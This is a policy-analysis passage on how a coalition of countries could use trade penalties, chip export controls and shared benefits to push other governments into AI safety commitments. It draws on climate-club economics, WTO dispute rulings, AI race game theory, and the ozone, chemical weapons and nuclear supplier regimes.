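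The best reply from supporters of clubs is that an agreement governments can refuse without penalty has to appeal to every government it is meant to include, even those that want no limits. It therefore tends to require little. Economic models of treaties show the same tendency, and the Geneva dialogue, WAICO and the Finnish and Norwegian declaration all fit the pattern.

Open forums can still be useful. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. If WAICO got the Chinese developers to test more thoroughly, it would reach companies and customers that an American bloc cannot.

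### Sharing AI in return for safety commitments

Some proposals would reward countries for accepting restrictions. One model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar bargain for AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use tools such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments.

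Such a bargain suits the priorities governments expressed in Geneva, where the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for guaranteed access for developing countries. It could also ease suspicion that the coalition wants to contain these countries and keep them poor, because the coalition would be helping them build hospitals and schools around AI.

Deciding what to share is difficult. If members give a country access to models or chips housed in the members' own data centres, they can monitor what it does and cut it off if it breaks the rules. But Europe depended on GPS in a similar way and decided to end that dependence. If members ship the chips instead, the country can trust the offer more, but the coalition loses much of its control. The MIRI draft's inspections and withdrawal rule are meant to solve this problem.

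Conditional rewards also exclude countries. A country that rejects the safety rules and is denied the computing power offered as a reward is in much the same position as one under a chip ban. It may resent this less than a ban, because the coalition has withheld something new rather than taken away something the country already had. Giving everyone the benefits would avoid even that resentment, but would also remove the incentive to join.

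### What trade law allows

Almost every penalty in these plans raises a problem under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Under the WTO's basic principle of non-discrimination, a country that gives an advantage to one country's goods must normally give it to the same goods from every WTO member. The principle also covers exports. A separate rule forbids most bans on imports and exports. A coalition that sold chips to its own members but refused them to outsiders would break both rules unless an exception applied. A parallel treaty with similar exceptions covers AI services, but it requires countries to open only the service markets they have promised to open.

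The general exceptions allow measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, among other aims, provided that a country does not apply them in an arbitrary or unjustifiably discriminatory way. The most useful precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles, which relied on a related exception for natural resources. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States had pursued it. The United States had negotiated seriously with only some countries, had given some three years to adapt and others four months, and had in effect required other countries to copy its own rules. It then accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well and tried to negotiate with everyone. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

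An AI coalition could follow that example by offering every outsider the same talks and the same time to adapt, and by accepting any safety regime that worked as well as its own. It would also have to apply the rules to its members. The American bloc would struggle to meet this condition, because it could hardly call a foreign model too dangerous to import while letting its own companies sell similar ones without restriction.

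Governments that restrict chips usually rely on the security exception instead. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. These include trade that supplies a military, and war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country may judge for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed:

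| Dispute and year of ruling | Measure | What the panel decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory | Panels can review whether an emergency exists. One did, so Russia won |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Saudi Arabia failed to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari broadcasts | An emergency existed, but sparing the pirates had no plausible link to security |
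| China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey against the United States, 2022 | The United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium | A worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency |
| Hong Kong against the United States, 2022 | The United States required Hong Kong's goods to carry the label "China" | Tensions over Hong Kong were not grave enough to be an emergency |

By these standards, export controls on advanced chips are the easiest penalty to defend, because armed forces use the chips. A ban on a foreign company's office software is much harder to connect with military supply. Its defenders would have to argue that the company's home country had created an emergency by refusing to restrain its AI developers. A panel might agree if that country were openly racing to build ASI, but probably not if it had merely declined to sign a treaty.

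A WTO ruling might not change much. The Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, as the United States did with both of its 2022 defeats. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States has since tightened some of them and relaxed others, but it still restricts sales of the most advanced chips.

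A coalition that wanted a stronger legal basis for excluding outsiders would need support from other governments. WTO rules allow measures that the UN Security Council requires, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto those. WTO members can also waive the rules for a particular scheme. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants to keep rebel groups from selling them. Most of the world accepted this ban, but its supporters had to persuade other governments first, which is what opponents of exclusion want an AI coalition to do.

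## When a penalty makes joining the better choice

Economists have studied free riding between countries most closely in the case of climate change. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost, while the benefit spreads across the world. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a trade-based solution. A group of countries would agree to charge polluters a minimum price for each ton of carbon dioxide, and would put a small tariff on all imports from countries that don't charge it. Most later work on climate clubs starts from this model, which also helps in judging how heavy an AI coalition's penalties would have to be.

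Nordhaus gives four conditions for a successful club:

1. The members share something valuable, as military allies share security.
2. Every member gains from belonging, even after paying its dues.
3. The members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves.
4. Nobody wants to leave.

### What a country does on its own

In Nordhaus's model, each country maximises its own welfare. It starts with its output, then subtracts what it spends on cutting emissions and the damage it suffers from climate change. For country i:

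Wᵢ = θᵢQ − αμᵢ²θᵢQ − γθᵢE

Q is world output and θᵢ is the country's share of it. The country chooses what fraction μᵢ of its emissions to cut, and α sets how expensive the cuts are. Because μᵢ is squared, cutting twice as much costs four times as much. E is world emissions, and γ is the damage one more ton does to the world. Nordhaus assumes that each country suffers this damage in proportion to its output.

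Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, and a country produces 10 percent of the world's economic output. If it emits one ton less, it saves itself $2.50 and everyone else $22.50, so it will keep cutting only while the next ton costs less than $2.50 to cut. In general, a country acting alone sets a carbon price of θᵢγ, where θᵢ is its share of world output and γ is the global damage per ton. The best price for the world is γ, or $25 in this example. Given the actual sizes of economies, Nordhaus calculates that countries acting alone would set prices averaging about 12 percent of the best level.

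The same reasoning applies to AI when the harm spreads widely, such as when criminals around the world use one country's unsafe model. A country that bears a tenth of the harm has reason to spend at most $1 to prevent $10 of it. The reasoning applies less well to artificial superintelligence (ASI) if Katzke and Futerman are right that a state racing to build ASI endangers itself.

### Why coalitions without penalties stay small

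Two countries can do better by acting together, because each then counts the damage to both. But Nordhaus finds that if all countries are identical and nobody penalises outsiders, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. He calls a coalition stable if no country or group of countries would gain by joining or leaving it.

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, use a simpler model that makes the reason easy to see. Imagine ten identical countries. One unit of restraint by any of them is worth 1 to each of the ten, and a country that exercises q units pays q²/2. A country acting alone exercises one unit. In a coalition of four, each member exercises four units, because it counts the benefit to all four. The payoffs (with numbers chosen here for illustration) are:

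| Members | Units of restraint by each member | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten countries joined, each would get a payoff of 50, compared with 9.5 if they all acted alone. But any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine stayed. Each member must do more as the coalition grows, so it gains more by leaving. A third country would do equally well inside or outside the coalition, and a fourth would do better outside.

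Nordhaus tested this on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalties for staying out. He started his model with the countries that had accepted binding targets and let them choose again whether to belong. The coalition collapsed in every simulation. He also cites a review of existing treaties by the economist Scott Barrett, which found that very few had got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those few used penalties from outside the dispute, such as the ozone treaty's trade ban.

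### Penalties from outside the dispute

The members of a coalition could threaten to abandon their own restraint if any country left. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty, because it uses only the choices already available in the dispute. It would harm the members as well as the country that left. With AI, the members would respond to a country racing towards ASI by joining the kind of race they formed the coalition to prevent.

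An external penalty comes from a separate relationship, usually trade. If a country refuses to protect whales, for example, others can tax its exports. Countries gain so much from trade that the threat of losing some of it can change their behaviour on other issues.

Nordhaus prefers tariffs because a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, and the importing government collects the tax. Members therefore have a selfish reason to carry out their threat, as long as the tariff stays low enough that the loss of trade doesn't outweigh these gains.

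An external penalty also works only if it threatens a relationship that the outsider still values. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) modeled trade and war between Russia and Ukraine and found that Ukraine's economic separation from Russia after 2014 made it less exposed to a war, but made full-scale war more likely because there was less trade left to lose. If the same is true of AI, it supports the objection that a country already cut off from chips has little left to lose.

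### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the United States stays out of a climate club that every other region has joined. Nordhaus estimates that it would emit about 800 million tons more each year than as a member. Each ton does $21 of damage to other countries, so the extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage a year. With a 2 percent tariff, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion a year.

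The penalty is smaller than the harm, but it only has to exceed what the country saves by staying out. In Nordhaus's example with a carbon price of $25, joining would cost the United States another $11.6 billion in emissions cuts and spare it $3.4 billion in climate damage. Staying out would therefore save it $8.2 billion, a little less than the $10 billion penalty.

With a 4 percent tariff, joining is clearly the better choice for the United States if all the other high-income countries have joined. Outside the coalition, it loses $15.6 billion a year to their tariffs. If it joins, it avoids that loss and gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Overall, joining leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off. Avoiding the penalty would be enough reason to join, but most of the incentive comes from being able to impose tariffs on outsiders.

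In a model that divided the world into 15 regions, Nordhaus tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined the coalition at any of the four prices.

| Carbon price | Cut in emissions if everyone joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2 or 3 percent brings in every region |
| $25 | 18% | 2 or 3 percent brings in every region |
| $50 | 36% | 5 percent achieves more than 90 percent of the possible gains |
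| $100 | 72% | Even 10 percent leaves some regions outside |

Raising the carbon price makes membership much more expensive but doesn't change what the tariff costs an outsider. At medium tariffs, a club that demanded a $100 carbon price would achieve less than one that demanded $50, because most countries would rather pay the tariff. Among the AI proposals, Belfield's reporting and testing rules are closer to the $25 club, and the MIRI draft's ban on large training runs is closer to the $100 club. The MIRI draft would probably need much heavier penalties to attract the same countries.

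Nordhaus's results also suggest which countries would join first. Canada joins in 88 percent of the cases with a tariff, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. The regions most likely to join trade a lot and can cut emissions cheaply. By analogy, a country that trades a lot and has no frontier AI developers would be the easiest to bring into an AI coalition, but its membership would do the least to reduce the danger directly and would matter mainly for the chips or markets it helped to withhold.

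### The trouble with side payments

A coalition could also pay reluctant countries to join, but Nordhaus warns that this can make the coalition unstable, a problem he calls the "stab-in-the-back syndrome". Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. They start with 100 each. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can respond by offering one of them 130 and keeping 170 for itself, which leaves the other with nothing. Whatever the division, two of the countries can always find another that gives them both more.

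He therefore allows no side payments in his model, though he would excuse the poorest countries from the full obligations. He also prefers a single carbon price to separate national targets, because negotiators then have only one number to argue about. A common cap on training runs has the same advantage. An agreement that also decided how many chips each member could have, or who paid for inspections, would give members more to argue about.

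In later models, limited payments between countries can help. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) finds that very small transfers would be enough to make a US-EU partnership better for both than the other stable partnerships. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) finds that payments funded by a carbon tax help poor countries far more than they hurt rich ones, but rich countries will leave if they have to pay too much. An AI coalition could probably afford some technical help for poorer members, as long as it fixed the terms before anyone joined.

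### Better models of trade, and larger demands

Nordhaus represented trade with a few simple equations. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) use a much more detailed model with 18 industries and calculate the penalties that would transfer the most from outsiders to members. They also let outsiders retaliate with tariffs. In their model, the founding members choose a carbon price and the other countries then decide whether to join, so the founders pick the highest price that everyone will accept.

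The results depend heavily on which countries found the club. If the European Union and the United States found it, they can get every country to accept a price of $53, which cuts world emissions by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the price rises to $89 and the cut to 28 percent, which is 68 percent of the cut that fully cooperating governments would make. This supports the MIRI researchers' view that including China from the start would allow a coalition to demand more.

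Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also tested tariffs based on the carbon in imported goods, which countries would have to pay whatever their governments did. These achieved only 3.4 percent of the possible reduction in emissions. One reason is that a foreign company can't lower a tariff based on its whole industry's average by cutting its own emissions. Tariffs work much better as a threat that a government can avoid by changing its policy. An import ban on AI services that only protected members' companies wouldn't give outside governments this reason to change their policies.

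Iverson suggests asking less of outsiders. In his tiered club, the United States and the European Union set a high carbon price for themselves and threaten tariffs on any country that doesn't charge at least 43 percent as much. This achieves 32 percent of the ideal reduction in emissions, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary club of the same two members. Each member is willing to do more because outsiders have to follow part of the way, and the milder demand makes retaliation less likely. Iverson expects critics to call the arrangement "neocolonial bullying". He replies that someone has to apply pressure, and that the outsiders gain the most because they avoid climate damage at lower cost.

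An AI coalition could require only testing and reports from most countries while its leading members accepted stricter limits. This would work for countries with no realistic chance of building ASI, but not for the others. A country that takes only 43 percent of the precautions needed to control an ASI may still lose control of it, whereas a carbon cut 43 percent as large as the leaders' still reduces emissions.

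Bourany finds that no tariff is high enough to make some countries join a climate club. His best club has a carbon tax of $110 per ton and a 50 percent tariff on outsiders, and it still leaves out several fossil fuel producers, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. A country that trades little and depends on oil income loses more from a carbon tax than it would from being cut off from trade completely. Taxing the oil and gas themselves does work, because that takes away the income these countries want to protect. The AI equivalent would be a penalty that reduces whatever an outsider expects to gain from AI. This might work on a government that wants export earnings from AI, but it is hard to see how it could work on one that wants military dominance.

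### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders won't retaliate with tariffs, because the climate treaty would forbid it. Hagen and Schneider drop this assumption and find that sanctions can break up a small coalition.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 15 equal countries, and that a tariff costs its target 3 and earns the country imposing it 1. If two countries tax each other, each loses 2. A member of a five-country coalition is in a tariff war with ten outsiders and loses 20. If it left, it would face tariffs from only the four remaining members and lose 8, so the sanctions give it a reason to leave. In a coalition of 12, a member loses 6 to the three outsiders but would lose 22 by leaving, so the sanctions give it a reason to stay. With N countries, the two losses are equal at (N + 1)/2 members, or eight in this example, and the sanctions favor staying in any larger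 coalition.

When Hagen and Schneider put real economies into a larger model, the smallest coalition that could survive a trade war had well over 50 percent of world GDP. Having no coalition was also always stable, so a club that could succeed might never form. *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, Hagen and Schneider's summary of their 2021 article, adds that sanctions can't succeed without both Europe and the United States.

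Farrokhi and Lashkaripour are more optimistic, even though they too allow retaliation. In their model, a club founded by the European Union alone still attracts every other country, as long as it doesn't demand too much. This is most likely because the founders in their model act first and stay committed, whereas Hagen and Schneider let any member leave when the trade war starts to hurt.

This is bad news for middle powers that want to confront both superpowers. Conjecture and ControlAI would start with a coalition that has 20 percent of world GDP, well below Hagen and Schneider's turning point, and the United States would be outside it. The coalition could still hold more than half of the trade in the goods that matter most for AI, such as chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. But outsiders can retaliate against any of its exports, so its share of those goods alone would not protect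 it.

### Sanctions in an AI race

Countries in Nordhaus's model gain nothing by being first, but in an AI race they might. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies sanctions in such a race. It builds on the AI race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), which has no sanctions. The competitors can be companies or countries, according to *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later overview.

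Two teams race for a large prize over many rounds, developing either safely or unsafely in each. Safe development slightly lowers a team's payoff and moves it at speed 1, while unsafe development has no such drawback and moves it at a faster speed, s. Teams that finish together share the prize, but a team that develops unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy has earned more.

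If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the outcome depends on p, the probability that a team that never takes precautions suffers a disaster:

- If p is below 0.33, both teams do better by racing unsafely, because the extra speed is worth the risk.
- If p is between 0.33 and 0.78, both would do better if both were safe, but a safe team loses to an unsafe one. Teams therefore learn to cut corners.
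- If p is above 0.78, cutting corners is so dangerous that teams learn to be safe without any outside pressure.

The lower limit is 1 − 1/s, and the upper limit is 1 − 1/(3s).

Teams can't enforce safety by copying a rival's last move, though this strategy can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. A team that starts safely and switches only after its rival has cut corners on safety is already behind and never catches up.

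Han and colleagues then add teams that always develop safely but slow down a rival that cut corners in the previous round. Punishing also slows the team that does it, but it can work even when both teams lose the same amount of speed. If the prize is large and the punishment is strong enough to stop the rival completely, safe teams that punish have the advantage throughout the middle range. Weaker punishment helps in only part of that range.

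Chip bans cost the seller money, whereas Nordhaus's tariffs work partly because their gains cover their costs to the countries that impose them. In a race, a ban can still be worth the lost sales, because slowing a rival can keep it from winning. Punishment works best, however, when it costs the punisher much less than the target.

If the risk of disaster is below 0.33, effective punishment also does harm, because it slows fast development that would have benefited everyone. Rewards that speed up safe teams avoid this problem, but they work only if they add more speed than they take away. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishment when it is clearly high. Governments that disagree about the risk from ASI are therefore likely to disagree about sanctions too.

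The good results also don't last by themselves. Once every team is safe, teams that never punish do just as well as teams that punish, and can gradually replace them. Unsafe teams then return. An AI coalition could go through the same cycle if its members let their sanctions lapse after a few quiet years.

In the model, a disaster hurts only the team that cut corners. Supporters of a halt worry most about an escaped ASI, which would hurt the careful teams too and so give them more reason to punish. The model's punishing teams also follow a fixed rule, whereas a government can decide each time whether enforcing a ban is worth the money.

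*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that unsafe choices were rarest when the private risk was highest. A chip ban puts an outsider further behind, so unless it stops the outsider or leads it to join, it could also make the outsider's AI projects slower but more reckless.

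### Where AI differs from carbon

A coalition member collects money when it taxes imports but loses sales when it refuses to export chips. Nordhaus chose tariffs because most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. An AI coalition could do the same by taxing AI services from outsiders instead of banning them, which would raise revenue and let members' companies keep using foreign models. But a tax on services would not stop an outsider from buying chips, so the coalition would still need export controls if it also wanted to slow the outsider's AI development.

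A single holdout can also do more damage in AI than in climate policy. When a country stays out of a climate club, the members' emissions cuts still limit warming. With a carbon price of $50 and a 6 percent tariff, two of Nordhaus's 15 regions stay out, and the world still gains $228 billion a year. Bourany's best club also leaves out Russia and Iran. If a single ASI could kill everyone, a coalition that left out one country capable of building one might only delay that outcome.

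How much a holdout matters depends on how likely each project is to cause a disaster. Suppose five countries are racing and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is about 41 percent. If four of them stop, it falls to 10 percent, so a partial coalition is well worth having. If each project were certain to end in disaster, stopping four of the five would not prevent it. The MIRI researchers' insistence on stopping every project makes most sense if each project is nearly certain to cause a disaster.

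Nordhaus acknowledges that his model doesn't cover a threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. He thinks many different combinations of effort could keep the world below such a threshold, so the coalition might be unstable, with groups of countries repeatedly joining and leaving. This is one reason his reassuring results about small tariffs may not apply directly to AI.

A country that refuses to restrict AI may also hope to gain a decisive advantage over every rival, which is much harder to value in dollars than anything it could gain by burning more coal. With a climate club, the United States can compare the cost of joining with the cost of a tariff, both in billions of dollars a year.

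### An illustration of tipping

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how the size of the coalition and the value of the race interact. Suppose the penalty to an outsider from exclusion is 20 times the coalition's share of the inputs needed for AI, such as chips, memory and chipmaking machines. A coalition with a quarter of those inputs can impose a penalty of 5, and one with all of them can impose 20.

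If complete exclusion carries a penalty of 20 and the penalty is proportional to the coalition's share, an outsider that values racing at 10 will join once that share reaches one half, because 20 × 0.5 = 10. One that values racing at 30 will never join, because the penalty can't exceed 20.

Now suppose the founders hold 30 percent of the inputs, and four other countries hold the rest:

| Country | Value it puts on racing | Coalition share at which it joins | Share of inputs it brings | Coalition's share if it joins |
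|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25% | 15% | 45% |
| B | 8 | 40% | 10% | 55% |
| C | 10 | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| D | 30 | Never | 20% | — |

At first, only A has reason to join. Once it does, the coalition is large enough to attract B, and with B it can attract C. If the founders had held only 20 percent, they could have imposed a penalty of 4, and A, B and C would all have stayed out. A small difference at the start can therefore decide whether a coalition ends up with 80 percent of the inputs or remains too weak to influence anyone. Conjecture and ControlAI hope for a tipping point of this kind.

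But their plan works only if the superpowers behave like C rather than D. With 80 percent of the inputs, the coalition can impose a penalty of only 16 on D, a little over half of what D hopes to gain. D may also expect to escape most of that penalty. If the penalty builds up evenly over ten years of exclusion and D expects to win the race in two, D will count only a fifth of it.

The coalition could increase the penalty by restricting trade in goods unrelated to AI. If this doubled the cost of exclusion, a coalition with 80 percent could impose a cost of 32, and D would join if it took the full cost into account. The coalition could also try to persuade D with evidence of the danger. If this led D to lower its estimate from 30 to 15, the original penalty of 16 would be enough. If neither approach worked, the coalition could still withhold its 80 percent of the inputs to slow D down.

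## What exclusion achieved with ozone-depleting, chemical and nuclear technology

In his review of treaties, Scott Barrett credited only a few external penalties with changing what countries did, including the ozone treaty's trade ban. Governments have used similar rules to control chemical weapons and nuclear technology, but the results have been less consistent, with some outsiders giving in and others still building nuclear weapons.

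### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so any country could benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own.

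Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1998. They later agreed to end almost all of it by the end of 1995, while developing countries had until 2010.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The original rules are in UNEP's *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, and members later tightened them. They worked in stages:

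1. From January 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from an outsider.
2. From January 1993, they could not export them to an outsider either. The 1987 text put this duty only on developing countries, but members soon extended it to everyone.
3. Members then banned imports of listed products that contained these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
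4. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, from circuit boards to frozen food.

They gave up on the fourth stage in 1993, because the traces that CFCs leave in such goods are expensive or impossible to detect.

An outsider could escape the bans without joining by showing that it met the same limits as members. Under the current text, a member counts as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, according to UNEP. South Korea broke the bans in 2008 and 2009 by selling about 55 tonnes of a CFC substitute to a country that had not accepted the limits on it. South Korea promised to stop, and the members took no further action.

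Another rule in the Montreal Protocol gave CFC exporters a reason to persuade the countries they supplied to join. The treaty calculated a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. CFCs sold to a non-member therefore counted against the exporting country's own consumption limit.

### Who joined for trade and who joined for money

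South Korea is the clearest example of a country that joined the Montreal Protocol because of trade. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that South Korea made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected that giving up these chemicals would cost much more than it would receive in aid. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets, so it joined in February 1992.

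The members never banned electronics made with CFCs, so South Korea seems to have responded largely to a threat they did not carry out. South Korea also had other reasons, including public concern about the ozone layer, technical help and the extra time the treaty gave developing countries. Money was probably a minor reason, because South Korea later agreed not to draw on the treaty's fund.

The trade ban alone did not persuade China and India to join. They had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, and their home markets were large enough that they could make and use CFCs without foreign customers. Both said they would join only if rich countries helped to pay for the change. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million for China and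 India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the members agreed on the fund, but many joined soon afterwards. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists Paraguay, Peru, Saudi Arabia and Senegal among the countries that joined between December 1992 and May 1993. The fund formally opened in December 1992 and the export ban began the next month, so we can't tell from the dates which of the two persuaded them.

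Experts disagree about how much the trade rules helped attract members. Brack, who studied them in 1996, concluded that they contributed significantly. Neumayer, in *Multilateral environmental agreements, trade and development*, considers it "next to impossible" to separate the effect of threatened trade restrictions from the effect of promised money. He is more confident that aid explains why so many developing countries kept to the limits after joining.

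The OECD suggests that the fund first brought in China and India, and that the ban then worked because the remaining outsiders had so few countries left to trade with that staying out made little sense. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 countries outside it had only about 2 percent of the world's people. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note that every country has since ratified it. Conjecture and ControlAI hope for a similar tipping effect with AI, although in the ozone case the United States and Europe were members from the beginning.

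Paying countries to join also led some to quickly build new capacity to make ozone-depleting chemicals so that they could claim more compensation for closing it. An AI coalition that paid outsiders for each chip they surrendered could encourage them to buy chips first.

Joining did not require immediate restraint either. Between 1986 and 1994, China's use of CFCs and halons rose by 95 percent and India's by 193 percent, and the rules allowed both increases. This delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, but a ten-year grace period for training large AI models would defeat the purpose of a halt.

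### Why substitutes mattered

Industry expected a CFC ban to be painful. American companies used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, and more than $128 billion of installed equipment depended on them. Manufacturers argued that they had no affordable alternative, but DuPont, the largest American producer, had said in October 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years if it had a good enough reason.

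The alternatives to CFCs were cheaper and better than almost anyone expected. In 1989 DuPont estimated that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace 32 percent of CFC use by 2000. Four years later it raised its estimate to 49 percent. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year.

Substitutes also changed what outsiders and reluctant members wanted. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, but the Chinese companies that had stopped using CFCs exported more. This helped persuade China to bring its deadline forward by five years. Companies had learned from the trade rules that products with CFCs had no future, and substitutes made that easy to accept.

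Good substitutes for CFCs let people keep using refrigerators under the Montreal Protocol. The treaty would have been a much harder test of exclusion if people had had to give them up. Even with these substitutes, smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1990s, mostly for people with old equipment to maintain.

### Chemicals that can make weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons completely. Many of their ingredients have ordinary uses, so the convention divides chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets different trade rules for each.

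| Schedule | Example | Trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | Banned from the start |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics | Members may export it if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful |

The rules are weakest for the chemicals that industry trades most, so an outsider loses fairly little by staying out. A country that wants chemical weapons can still import many useful ingredients if its promises are believable.

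The United States was one of the countries the trade limits could have hurt. Its chemical manufacturers warned that they might lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect. The companies had helped negotiate the treaty and already supported it, so the threatened losses probably strengthened an existing lobby more than they created one.

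The convention now has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt has long refused to join unless Israel joins the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and losing chemical trade has not changed its position. Most members had no chemical weapons and little wish to acquire them, so their joining is weak evidence that the penalty had an effect.

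Syria had chemical weapons and stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for 13 years after the treaty's ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members began. It joined in 2013, weeks after its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. This is a rare case where the threat of force made a government sign a treaty. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again.

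### How nuclear suppliers learned to exclude

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but it had never joined the NPT, and inspectors had no right to check.

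The next year, seven supplier countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to cooperate during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. This is a useful precedent for American and Chinese cooperation on AI, although the two superpowers were restricting other countries and kept their own weapons.

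The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and published its first guidelines in 1978. They contained a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that members would export only under safeguards, which let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the exports and account for the nuclear material involved.

These safeguards covered what the buyer imported and what it produced with the imports. A country could therefore run an imported reactor under inspection while it built a secret plant with its own technology. Several suppliers, including the United States, began to demand broader safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly with industrial equipment not on the trigger list.

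In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards, which required a country without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities before members would sell it a reactor or fuel. The group also started to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

An AI coalition would face the same choice. It could track only the chips it sold, which would resemble the 1978 rules, or sell chips only to countries that let inspectors check all their large data centres. The nuclear suppliers adopted their stricter rule 18 years after India's test, and they still have no treaty behind it. Each of the 48 member governments applies the guidelines through its own export laws, and the group can change the guidelines only by consensus.

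### Countries that gave up or opened up

Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the NPT for decades and built secret plants to enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Restrictions by foreign suppliers slowed them but did not stop them. In 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, and in 1987 Brazil announced that it could too.

By then both countries were returning to civilian rule, and their rivalry was fading. Their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two governments created a joint inspection agency and agreed to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear facilities. They also wanted foreign technology and investment, which suppliers were increasingly reluctant to provide without full inspections. Exclusion had not kept nuclear technology from either country, but it gave the new governments a reason to accept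 inspections.

South Africa went further and built six nuclear bombs. In the 1970s the United States stopped supplying it with reactor fuel, and South Africa responded by enriching its own uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ended the weapons programme soon after he took office in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk disclosed the bombs in 1993.

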